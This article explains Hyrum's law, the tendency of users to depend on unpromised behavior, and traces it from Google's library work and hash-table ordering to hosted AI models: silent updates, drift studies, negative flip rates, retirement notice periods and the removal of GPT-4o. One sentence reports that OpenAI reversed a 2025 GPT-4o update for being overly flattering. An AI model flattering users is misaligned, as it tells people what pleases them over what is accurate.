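# Hyrum's law and dependence on the behavior of AI models

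## What Hyrum's law says and where it came from

Hyrum's law is the observation that when many people build on a piece of software, between them they eventually rely on nearly everything it visibly does, including things its makers never promised. It is named after Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, and engineers mostly bring it up when a harmless-looking change has broken somebody else's program. Companies that offer AI models over the internet have the same problem, because their customers also build on behavior that nobody guaranteed.

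Most programs do part of their work by calling on other programs. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests through which one program uses another. For example, a weather app sends a city's name to a weather service and gets a temperature back. The contract is what the provider promises about those requests in its documentation or terms. The implementation is how the provider's software produces the answer. Wright compares the two to parts of a car. The driver uses the steering wheel and pedals and can ignore the engine, so in theory the manufacturer can replace the engine without retraining drivers.

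Wright claims that this freedom shrinks as an API gains users. Once it has enough of them, the promises in the contract stop mattering, and "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody." Observable behavior means anything a user can notice from outside, promised or not, such as the system's speed, the order of its results or the wording of its errors.

### From library edits to a law

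Wright spent five years improving Google's core libraries (ready-made code that other programs call) in the programming language C++, and then worked on tools for changing code in bulk. Google's codebase had more than 100 million lines, according to *Titus Winters* (2017), a speaker's page from the C++ conference CppCon. Winters, who led the C++ library work, reported in *Non-Atomic Refactoring and Software Sustainability* (2018) that the bulk changes had involved nearly a million commits, or recorded edits, over five years. Google was making about 20 of these changes a week, each consisting of 50 to 10,000 commits.

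At that volume, trivial edits kept breaking distant systems. Wright described one case in a 2024 interview on the podcast Software Engineering Radio. His team was reorganizing some basic code for handling files and changed a comment, which is text that the computer ignores. The edit moved the lines below it, which changed the line number in a logged error message. A test elsewhere then failed because somebody had pasted the whole message into it, including the line number.

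Wright credits Winters with naming the law after him and spreading the idea. His own names for it were "The Law of Implicit Interfaces", in his essay on the subject, and "The Law of Implicit Dependencies", in a footnote in *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), which he and Winters edited with Tom Manshreck. If the automatic transcript of the interview is right, Wright said that the name "Hyrum's law" came out of the book, but it was in print before that. Winters used it in his paper for a June 2018 workshop, listed the law among the things engineers should accept as axioms, and dated Wright's statement of it to 2014. On 11 August 2018 Willison (2018) quoted the law on his weblog, again under Wright's name. The book's opening chapter then presented it as the most important lesson about the difference between code that works and code that people can maintain.

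Wright did not present the idea as new. He pointed to an xkcd comic on the subject and to the programmer Joel Spolsky's "Law of Leaky Abstractions", which is about how hidden details escape through interfaces. Wright added an argument about numbers, which he develops step by step in his essay.

Nobody can understand all of a large system, so people work through interfaces and trust these to separate them from the implementation. But users then start relying on details of the implementation, some of which the interface exposes on purpose and others they learn through long use. Wright gives the example of speed. An interface may come with no guarantee of speed, but users who have always had quick responses will write programs that need them, and a slower version will then break those programs without violating any written guarantee. Wright uses the term "implicit interface" for the behaviors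 that users have come to rely on without a guarantee. It forms gradually, and users generally don't notice that they are creating it.

Each user relies on only part of what a system does. One program may need its speed, and another the order of its results. As the number of users grows, they collectively rely on more of the system's behavior. In the limit, the implicit interface matches the implementation exactly, and any change will violate somebody's expectations. Programmers call this constraint bug-for-bug compatibility, which means keeping even a system's faults unchanged because users rely on them. Wright thought that thorough automated testing might, with luck, detect these hidden expectations, but he did not think it could make them any less troublesome.

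Google had encountered a large case in 2006, when it replaced its compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run, for the first time in about five years. Most of its code had only ever been compiled with one version. According to the Google book, dependencies on that version had built up throughout the codebase, and a team of mostly volunteers had a miserable time removing them.

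### Hash tables

The book's worked example uses a hash table, which stores items so that a program can find any one of them quickly. A formula turns each item into a number, which determines where the item goes. The order in which the items come back out depends on the formula and the table's internal layout, and it usually looks arbitrary to a person. In the example, somebody puts in apple, banana, carrot, durian and eggplant, and gets back durian, carrot, apple, eggplant, banana.

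Many programmers end up relying on that order, usually by accident, even though most know they shouldn't. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, a Google engineer's post from February 2021, describes how this happened in Java. The documentation for Java's standard hash table disclaims any guarantee about order, but the order stayed the same for years and changed only with some of the major releases. A programmer might write a test that expects three items in a certain order, and once it passes, nobody thinks about it again. A group of tests might also work only because the test that does the setup happens to run first. An engineer who moves a large company's code to the next version of Java may find thousands of these dependencies.

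The dependence can also spread to other programs. If a library copies values out of a hash table into its reply to another program, that program's author may come to rely on the values' order without knowing about the hash table.

Providers still have good reasons to change the order. Faster hashing methods produce different orders, and so do defenses against hash flooding, an attack in which someone who knows the hashing formula sends data chosen to slow the table down. When Java 7 changed the order, the developers of JUnit, a testing tool, gave in and added to their specification an order matching the Java 6 behavior, which had been accidental.

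Other teams did the opposite and deliberately shuffled the order so that nobody could rely on it. Go has done this since 2012, and Python has done it by default since the same year. Google's own build of Java also changes the order from one run of a program to the next. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* treats shuffling as a permanent fix, once the affected teams had repaired their tests.

Engineers had added the randomness to leave users nothing to depend on, but according to the Google book, some code came to depend on the randomness itself. That code uses the shuffled order as an inefficient random-number generator and would break if the shuffling were removed. The trade was probably still a good one, since far fewer people can want a bad random-number generator than want a stable order.

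### How many users are enough

A simple model shows why numbers matter so much. It is an illustration and not Wright's own. Suppose that each of n users relies on some particular behavior with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that one given user doesn't rely on it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance that somebody does is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

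Suppose the chance p that a given user relies on the behavior is 1 in 100,000. The chance that at least one user relies on it is then about 1% with 1,000 users, 63% with 100,000, and over 99.99% with a million.

That covers one behavior, but Wright wrote about "all" of them. If a system has 1,000 such behaviors, each with the same odds and independent of the others, then with 100,000 users, on average about 368 of the behaviors would have nobody relying on them. With a million users, the chance that every behavior has at least one user relying on it is about 96%.

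The model doesn't distinguish between a behavior that one person needs and one that half the users need, and at a million users the expected number of dependents is only ten. It also doesn't account for how badly a change hurts them, so a test that takes five minutes to repair counts the same as a payment system that stops. And it assumes that users are independent, when real users copy each other's code and build on the same intermediate libraries. If all of them did whatever one of them does, a million users would be no more likely than a single user to produce a dependency, but a change to a behavior they depended on would affect all million at once.

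Harrand, Benelallam and colleagues (2019), in *API Beauty is in the eye of the Clients*, contrasted Hyrum's law with earlier findings that users rely on only a small part of most APIs. They analyzed 829,410 pieces of software that declared a dependency on the 94 most popular libraries in Maven Central, the main public repository of Java code. Across all versions of the libraries, the median share of public types (the classes and similar units that a library offers) that had no users was 71.8%. In the most popular version of each library, the median was 2.6%. One utility library with 21,959 users had no unused types among its 112. A database library with only 453 users was an exception to this pattern, with 81.8% of its 2,746 types unused.

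Somebody depended on almost every part of these libraries, but most users depended on very little. Harrand and colleagues calculated that, for half of the libraries, maintainers could hide at least 88% of the types in use and still leave more than three quarters of the users unaffected.

Smaller groups of users leave more of an API unused. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) covers 50 dependent projects for each library, and on average those projects used 16% of the available methods. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (Zaki and Cadar, 2025), which also discusses the law by name, examines 21 C libraries, most of them with a few hundred users. Every function had a user in five of the libraries. The other 16 each had at least one unused function, and in the worst case 61% of functions were unused. The two studies count different units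 in different languages, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but both results fit what Wright would expect.

They also test Wright's claim only indirectly, because all three count published parts of an API, which the provider meant people to use. The bolder half of his claim concerns things like speed, ordering and line numbers, and the evidence for it is mostly maintainers' testimony.

Read literally, "all" is too strong for most of these libraries. Wright uses it to describe the tendency taken to its logical extreme. He also never says how many users are enough, which makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can always answer that a behavior nobody depends on hasn't had enough users yet. It is safer to read the law as a warning about the odds of dependence than as a prediction about any particular behavior.

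### Whose fault it is

The law describes what users do without assigning blame. Many engineers do blame users who rely on something the contract never offered, and think the provider owes them nothing. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, holds that everything outside the contract should be open to change. Winters makes the related point that code can happen to work today without anyone having agreed to support it. Wright himself told Software Engineering Radio that nobody should write a test that depends on a line number.

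In reply, the Google book concedes most of this. A provider who states its promises clearly does gain some freedom to make changes. But how hard a change is also depends on how useful people found the behavior being changed, and even good engineers with careful code review don't follow published contracts perfectly. The book compares Hyrum's law to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Engineers can build efficient machines even though entropy never decreases, and they can likewise reduce the effect of Hyrum's law even though they can't eliminate it.

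The book also suggests that whether a user has made an error depends on how long the code must last. Relying on hash order is harmless in a script that will run once on one machine and then be discarded. It becomes a mistake when the code has to outlive the language version it runs on, and the person writing it often doesn't know whether it will have to.

Even when the error is obvious, pointing it out doesn't fix the broken code. The engineer with thousands of failing Java tests still has to complete the upgrade. Feathers likewise expects people to use methods that a library's developers left visible but never meant as part of the API, even when told not to, and to complain when those methods change. In this way, users can force a provider to maintain compatibility it never wanted to offer.

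### Hosted AI models

Customers also reach a hosted AI model, one that runs on its provider's computers, through an API. The customer's program sends a request that names a model and contains a prompt, the text with the instructions and any material to work on, and it gets generated text back. The contract usually specifies the format of the request and the reply much more tightly than the content, so the tone and length of the answers are largely observable behavior that nobody promised. The name in the request may refer to a snapshot, a fixed and usually dated version of the model, or it may be an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. A program that uses an alias may therefore start getting answers from a different model even though its author hasn't changed it. A silent update is a change in behavior that reaches users under the same name and without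 notice. Deprecation is the provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model or interface, together with the period that follows, and shutdown is the date after which requests to the withdrawn model fail. Users of an old library can often keep a copy and go on running it, but customers of a hosted model usually have no copy to keep.

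## When a model changes under the same name

The contract for a hosted model mostly covers the format of requests, price and availability, and guarantees little about the answers. Customers may still come to rely on the answers' tone, length and formatting, on which requests the model refuses, on its speed and even on its typical mistakes. A company that knows where its model usually goes wrong may have staff check only those cases. If an update moves the mistakes elsewhere, staff will miss them, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because of its tone alone, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as overly flattering.

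Java's hash table returned its entries in the same order every time for years, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Users therefore rely on tendencies instead of exact answers. For example, they might rely on the model nearly always replying with a single word when the prompt asks for one.

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so repeated runs are needed to tell whether its tendencies have changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* with 1,506 opinion poll questions. When they put the questions twice to the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed. For the June version, 7.0% differed. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than random variation would explain.

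The name "Hyrum's law" rarely appears in writing about AI models. One exception is tianpan.co's blog post *Why Deprecating an AI Feature Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which argues that the contract for an AI feature is the model's observed behavior, including its phrasing and how it handles ambiguity. Wright would call this the implicit interface, since nobody promised any of it. The post is evidence only that people have made the connection.

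Other people make the same complaint without naming Hyrum's law. Willison quoted the law on his weblog in 2018 but didn't mention it in July 2023, when he asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that kept changing without documentation. He doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, and thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023). The researchers who have measured such changes also mostly write about "drift" or "regression" rather than Hyrum's law.

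### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Willison was commenting on a dispute over the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their most striking result, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was checking for factors. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from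 its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers regularly adjust behavior afterwards through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor read the original paper as showing a large change in behavior and no loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the June result fits the critics' account well. The March result is harder to reconcile with it, possibly because the critics had left out composites with factors below 30, which are easier to recognize as composite.

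The distinction matters for judging whether GPT-4 got worse, but it doesn't much help someone whose program has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that users put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their purposes, and that those prompts can fail after an update even if the model still has the capability.

In the paper's coding test, Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for the code only. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers ran and passed the tests without editing. In June only 10% did, mainly because the model had started to put formatting marks around its code, probably so it would display neatly in a chat window. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. The newer model wrote better code, but any program that ran its output directly would have broken.

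Smaller changes could also break software. When the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets, but it capitalized the word inside them. A person would hardly notice this, but a program looking for an exact match would fail.

Some changes helped. In one test using LangChain, a popular toolkit for building programs around language models, GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. LangChain expected replies in a set format, and in at least one case the March version had found the right answer but the toolkit couldn't read its reply.

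### One update, several prompts

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) examined how model updates affect different prompts for labeling online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The study used five models from the GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each pairing of an older and a newer model as an update, for ten updates in total. With four prompts and two sets of comments, there were 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and in 33 of those it fell by more than 5%.

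Of these pairings, only the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo shared an alias. The others weren't silent updates, because the models had different names and a customer would have had to switch on purpose or after a deprecation. Accuracy fell in three of the eight comparisons between the two gpt-3.5-turbo versions, so the 58.8% figure is a poor guide to how often a silent update does harm.

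That update had opposite effects on customers who used different prompts. On the general set of comments, accuracy with the simplest prompt fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy with a prompt that included two worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. A provider that tested only the second prompt would have seen an improvement. Random variation doesn't explain most of the new errors. Across all the updates, in 63.8% of the cases where an answer went from right to wrong, the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

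### Asking for a fixed version

The obvious defense is to request a snapshot instead of an alias. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of common weaknesses in programs that use language models, includes failing to do this. The advice depends on the snapshot staying the same.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found that a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 had apparently changed within a year. The experiment asked models how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to the snapshot in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The first time, founders from elite universities received 16,950 euros more on average. A year later the gap was 12,966 euros. A joint test of nine such effects, including gender and origin, gave a probability of 0.005 that differences this large would arise by chance. When Facchini repeated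 the run five weeks later, the effect of an elite university had barely changed, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation for the earlier change.

The cause is unknown. A provider can change the equipment, safety filters or default settings around a model without changing the model itself. Facchini also didn't record in 2025 which model the server reported using, so the evidence that both runs used the same snapshot comes from the code that sent the requests. A result from one snapshot on one task doesn't show that snapshots in general are unstable. They still protect customers from the larger changes that occur when a provider moves an alias.

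Providers sometimes openly replace the model behind a name. From 8 October 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its documentation said so. A customer who missed the notice would have experienced the change as a silent update. Facchini also reviewed documents from six companies that serve models and concluded that the companies change and retire models at their own discretion.

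### What prompts leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing Hyrum's law on models, although it calls its subject underspecification, where a prompt leaves out something its author needs. In one example, a developer's prompt for a travel adviser describes the job and asks for a friendly tone but doesn't mention weather warnings. If the model gives the warnings anyway, the developer sees good answers and has no reason to add the instruction. Programmers come to rely on hash order in much the same way.

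The researchers wanted to know whether such unstated requirements are more fragile than stated ones. They chose explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions as tasks, and collected possible requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions about what could go wrong, and errors in actual outputs. Three people reviewed the lists, and the researchers kept the requirements that at least one reviewer considered important, 20 for each task.

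Each prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often, which let them compare results for the same requirement with and without it in the prompt. A short program or another language model checked whether each output met each requirement. In a sample that people also checked, the model's results matched theirs 95.6% of the time on average.

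They ran the prompts on three dated versions of GPT-4o, to simulate silent updates, and on three versions of Meta's Llama 3 model, to simulate a deliberate move to a new model. They measured how often each prompt's outputs met each requirement before and after every update.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They reached that rate most often for format requirements (70.7% of cases) and much less often for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as the weather warnings.

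After most updates, models met a given requirement about as well as before or better, but in 22.9% of cases they did worse. When the prompt left a requirement out, the success rate fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

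The comparison may understate the difference. Models met unstated requirements less often to begin with, by 22.6% on average, so the rates for many of these requirements had less room to fall.

Even a rate of 5.9% can be a problem for an application with many unstated requirements. If it has ten, and each independently has a 5.9% chance of a large drop at the next update, the chance that at least one drops is 1 − 0.941^10, or about 46%. This is only a rough illustration, because real requirements probably aren't independent. An update that makes answers shorter, for example, will affect several at once.

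The match with Hyrum's law isn't exact, because a prompt is a customer's request that the provider hasn't promised to fulfill. The provider had guaranteed none of the requirements, stated or unstated. Stating a requirement in the prompt made it safer, but stated requirements still suffered large drops about half as often as unstated ones.

Putting every requirement in the prompt doesn't work well either. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. A developer may therefore do better to leave out what the model already does by default, but an update is more likely to change behavior that the prompt doesn't specify.

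Yang and colleagues wrote their own prompts instead of studying users. They chose requirements that developers plausibly want, but didn't count how many applications needed them. Chen and colleagues and Ma and colleagues didn't count dependents either. All three studies establish that behavior outside the contract changes, sometimes drastically, but not that somebody relies on it, which is also part of Hyrum's law. Harrand and colleagues could count the users of Java libraries because the dependent software was in a public repository, but most companies keep their prompts and the programs around them private.

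### Negative flips

Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. On a medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8% between March and June 2023, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The update introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected.

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the update spoils:

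negative flip rate = (old right and new wrong) ÷ (old right)

Suppose that the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 850, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. If the new model gets 40 of the original 800 wrong, the negative flip rate is 40 ÷ 800, or 5%. It still gets the other 760 right, along with 90 of the 200 that the old model got wrong. The two accuracy figures alone are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 150, which is a rate of up to 18.75%.

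Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the rate for real updates and tried to predict which answers would flip. They used small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Five of the six updates were between comparable versions. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much bigger jump, and they treated it separately. They turned off random sampling so that it couldn't cause flips. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the five comparable updates.

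| Benchmark | Task | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA | Hard multiple-choice science questions | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | Writing code | 10.1% | 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 combinations of update and benchmark, and every one of them had negative flips. In the most extreme case, an update to Mistral raised accuracy on MATH by 1.8 percentage points, but the new version failed more than half of the problems the old one had solved. The rates on GPQA partly reflect luck. The models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the new version would repeat only by chance.

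If a provider or customer could tell which answers were likely to flip, it could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. Some signs come from a single model, such as the new model's confidence, which is based on the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for instance by measuring how much less likely the old model was to write the new model's answer. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, and the comparisons helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No single sign was best for every task and update, and combining the comparisons rarely beat the best one alone.

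The predictions also got worse under realistic conditions, where nobody knows in advance which of the old model's answers were correct. On MMLU-Pro, when the researchers looked only at questions the old model had answered correctly, confidence ranked a flipped answer as riskier than an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. Without that restriction, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance.

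Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. They reported three cases, choosing the warning sign for each after seeing the results. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2 on GSM8K, confidence caught 40.0% of the flips, while a comparison between versions caught 26.7% and slightly lowered overall accuracy. For an update to Llama on MBPP, a comparison caught 30.8%, with no net gain. The only clear benefit came with an update to Gemma on HumanEval, where a comparison caught 29.4% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, while confidence caught none. Sending a question back discards the new model's answer, which may have been better.

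Customers of a closed hosted model would find this harder to copy, because Sheng and Lu relied on internal measurements that such models don't expose. The old model also has to be running, and *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that every request to a withdrawn model fails from its shutdown date, leaving nothing to fall back to.

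## When a model is withdrawn

The chapter on deprecation in *Software Engineering at Google* calls removing a system "the ultimate change" because all of its behaviors disappear at once. The chapter connects this to Hyrum's law, since a system with more users has more unexpected uses and is harder to remove. A replacement also has to differ from the old system to be worth switching to, so somebody has to check every use of the old system against the new one.

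Inside Google, the team removing a system can do much of this work itself by searching the company's code for uses and editing them. To find dependencies that a search misses, teams switch the old system off for longer and longer periods before the final date and see what breaks. A company that sells access to a hosted model can't edit its customers' programs and usually can't see them. It can tell which accounts are still sending requests to the model, email their owners, recommend a replacement and set a shutdown date.

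### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for image models and specialized variants, such as versions for coding. Preview models, which are early releases, may get only two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal compliance. On 14 October 2026 it announced that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. These models appear to qualify for six months' notice but got three, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list of deprecations.

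Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and often gives little more. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on 30 November 2026, 61 days after the notice. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. Customers can therefore check how long a model is safe from retirement, but they may get only 60 days' warning of the actual shutdown.

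Google's notice periods have varied widely, with 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15 days for several Veo video models and 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, had separate rules as of May 2026. It announced a stable model's retirement date once a successor was out and blocked new access a month before that date.

Google sometimes redirects requests for a retired model instead of letting them fail, as it did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Since 1 December 2026, it has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements. Google gave customers 29 days' notice. In September, it had told them that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Redirection can still break a program, since the newer model does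 not accept some of the old settings.

### Keeping the weights

A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, largely determine how it responds. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, the needs of researchers, and the possibility that retirement matters to the models.

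Stored weights make it possible to bring a model back, but a customer's program needs a model that is running. Anthropic said that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the promise to preserve weights as a first step and wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models.

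Anthropic has since done this for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and to developers who request API access. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every model.

### What developers did when models shut down

*When the Model Retires*, a September 2026 study by Hyungjin Lukas Kim of Myongji University, measured how developers respond to retirements. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for commits that mentioned a retired model or service along with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects. Kim matched them to the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published, and kept 5,139 that seemed to move a program off a deprecated model. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already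 shut down.

Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Others updated a list of models or moved a program onto the model being withdrawn. These false matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it. Correcting for them raised the share of migrations that came after shutdown from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

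Kim's abstract says these late migrations came after the application had started to fail, but the sample doesn't support that for most of them. The two readers classified only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs of broken systems. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% were tidying. If the same proportions held throughout, about a third of all migrations (0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33) were late repairs. The true figure could be higher, because developers don't always mention a failure when they record a fix. But some of the programs may not have been in use, and others may have kept working. For example, Google pointed the name of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the retired models in the study, to a newer model on the day it shut down.

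The method also misses anyone who switched models without naming the old one in a public commit. A developer who keeps the model's name in a private settings file can switch early without appearing in the data, so the study may underestimate how prepared developers are.

### Does longer notice help?

After the correction, Kim found that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of these retirements. The table lists the uncorrected figures for each OpenAI and Anthropic retirement with at least 20 migrations.

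| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
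| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Much of the gap between the two companies comes from the last row, which covers the Assistants API. This was an OpenAI service for building chat assistants, and OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. Excluding that row, 78% of the OpenAI migrations in the table were late, compared with 86% for Anthropic.

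The Assistants API was also unusual because developers had to rewrite code instead of just changing a model's name, and Kim acknowledges that this may have encouraged them to plan. Kim collected the data only about a month after the shutdown, and across the whole study only 27% of late fixes arrived within a month. If the same holds here, the late share for the Assistants API will eventually be about 37%, still the lowest in the table. A year's notice probably helps, but Kim only observed what happened under existing policies, and the evidence that six months works better than two is weak.

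Many developers seem to have learned about a shutdown when their requests to the model failed. In the week after Anthropic shut down each of three models, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in an average week over the previous two months. Some wrote that they had found out from the error message. An email to the account's owner doesn't help if the owner was a contractor who has left.

### How programs broke

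In 94% of the migrations Kim examined, the developer had to edit the program's source code because the model's name was written into it. Most edits were small, with a median of two files changed and 14 lines added. Programs that used a fine-tuned model needed a median of 693 new lines, because the extra training didn't carry over to the replacement.

About 8% of genuine migrations involved a silent failure, in which the program hid the error from its users. Some programs displayed an apology as if the model had written it, and others returned an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

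Few developers responded by leaving the provider. Among commits that named the new model, 8% switched to another company and 16% added a second provider. Software that makes it easier to switch between providers didn't lead developers to move sooner. Experience didn't help the 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, which were late 73% of the time both at the first and afterwards.

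These results mainly show that programs depend on a model being available, which is part of the service that the provider sells. That is a weaker claim than Hyrum's law, which is about dependence on behavior that nobody promised. Kim's data contain only hints of such dependence. About 8% of the commits changed prompts, possibly because the old wording had suited the old model. Most developers just replaced one model name with another, and only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned tests that might reveal a difference. Either the new model did everything these developers needed, or they hadn't yet noticed what was missing.

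### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users were much more specific about what they had lost when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. GPT-4o had been the default for most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Developers could still use it through the API.

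Users protested on Reddit, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models "that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake".

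On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It had since added personality settings and better support for creative work to newer models. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

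*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that 0.1% could still represent about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Wright described this effect of scale. The percentage may also understate GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because Altman had restored it only for paying users and OpenAI didn't say whether the 0.1% was a share of those users or of all users.

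OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and moved old conversations to newer models. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI set a separate timetable for withdrawing GPT-4o from the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a notice on 18 November 2025 for one GPT-4o model, chatgpt-4o-latest, and its shutdown on 17 February 2026. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* described it as a chat-only version and noted that other versions would remain. OpenAI scheduled the oldest remaining snapshot, from May 2024, to shut down on 23 October 2026 and the last two on 14 January 2027. A developer using one of the last two will have had GPT-4o for 11 months longer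 than most ChatGPT subscribers.

### Working routines and personal attachment

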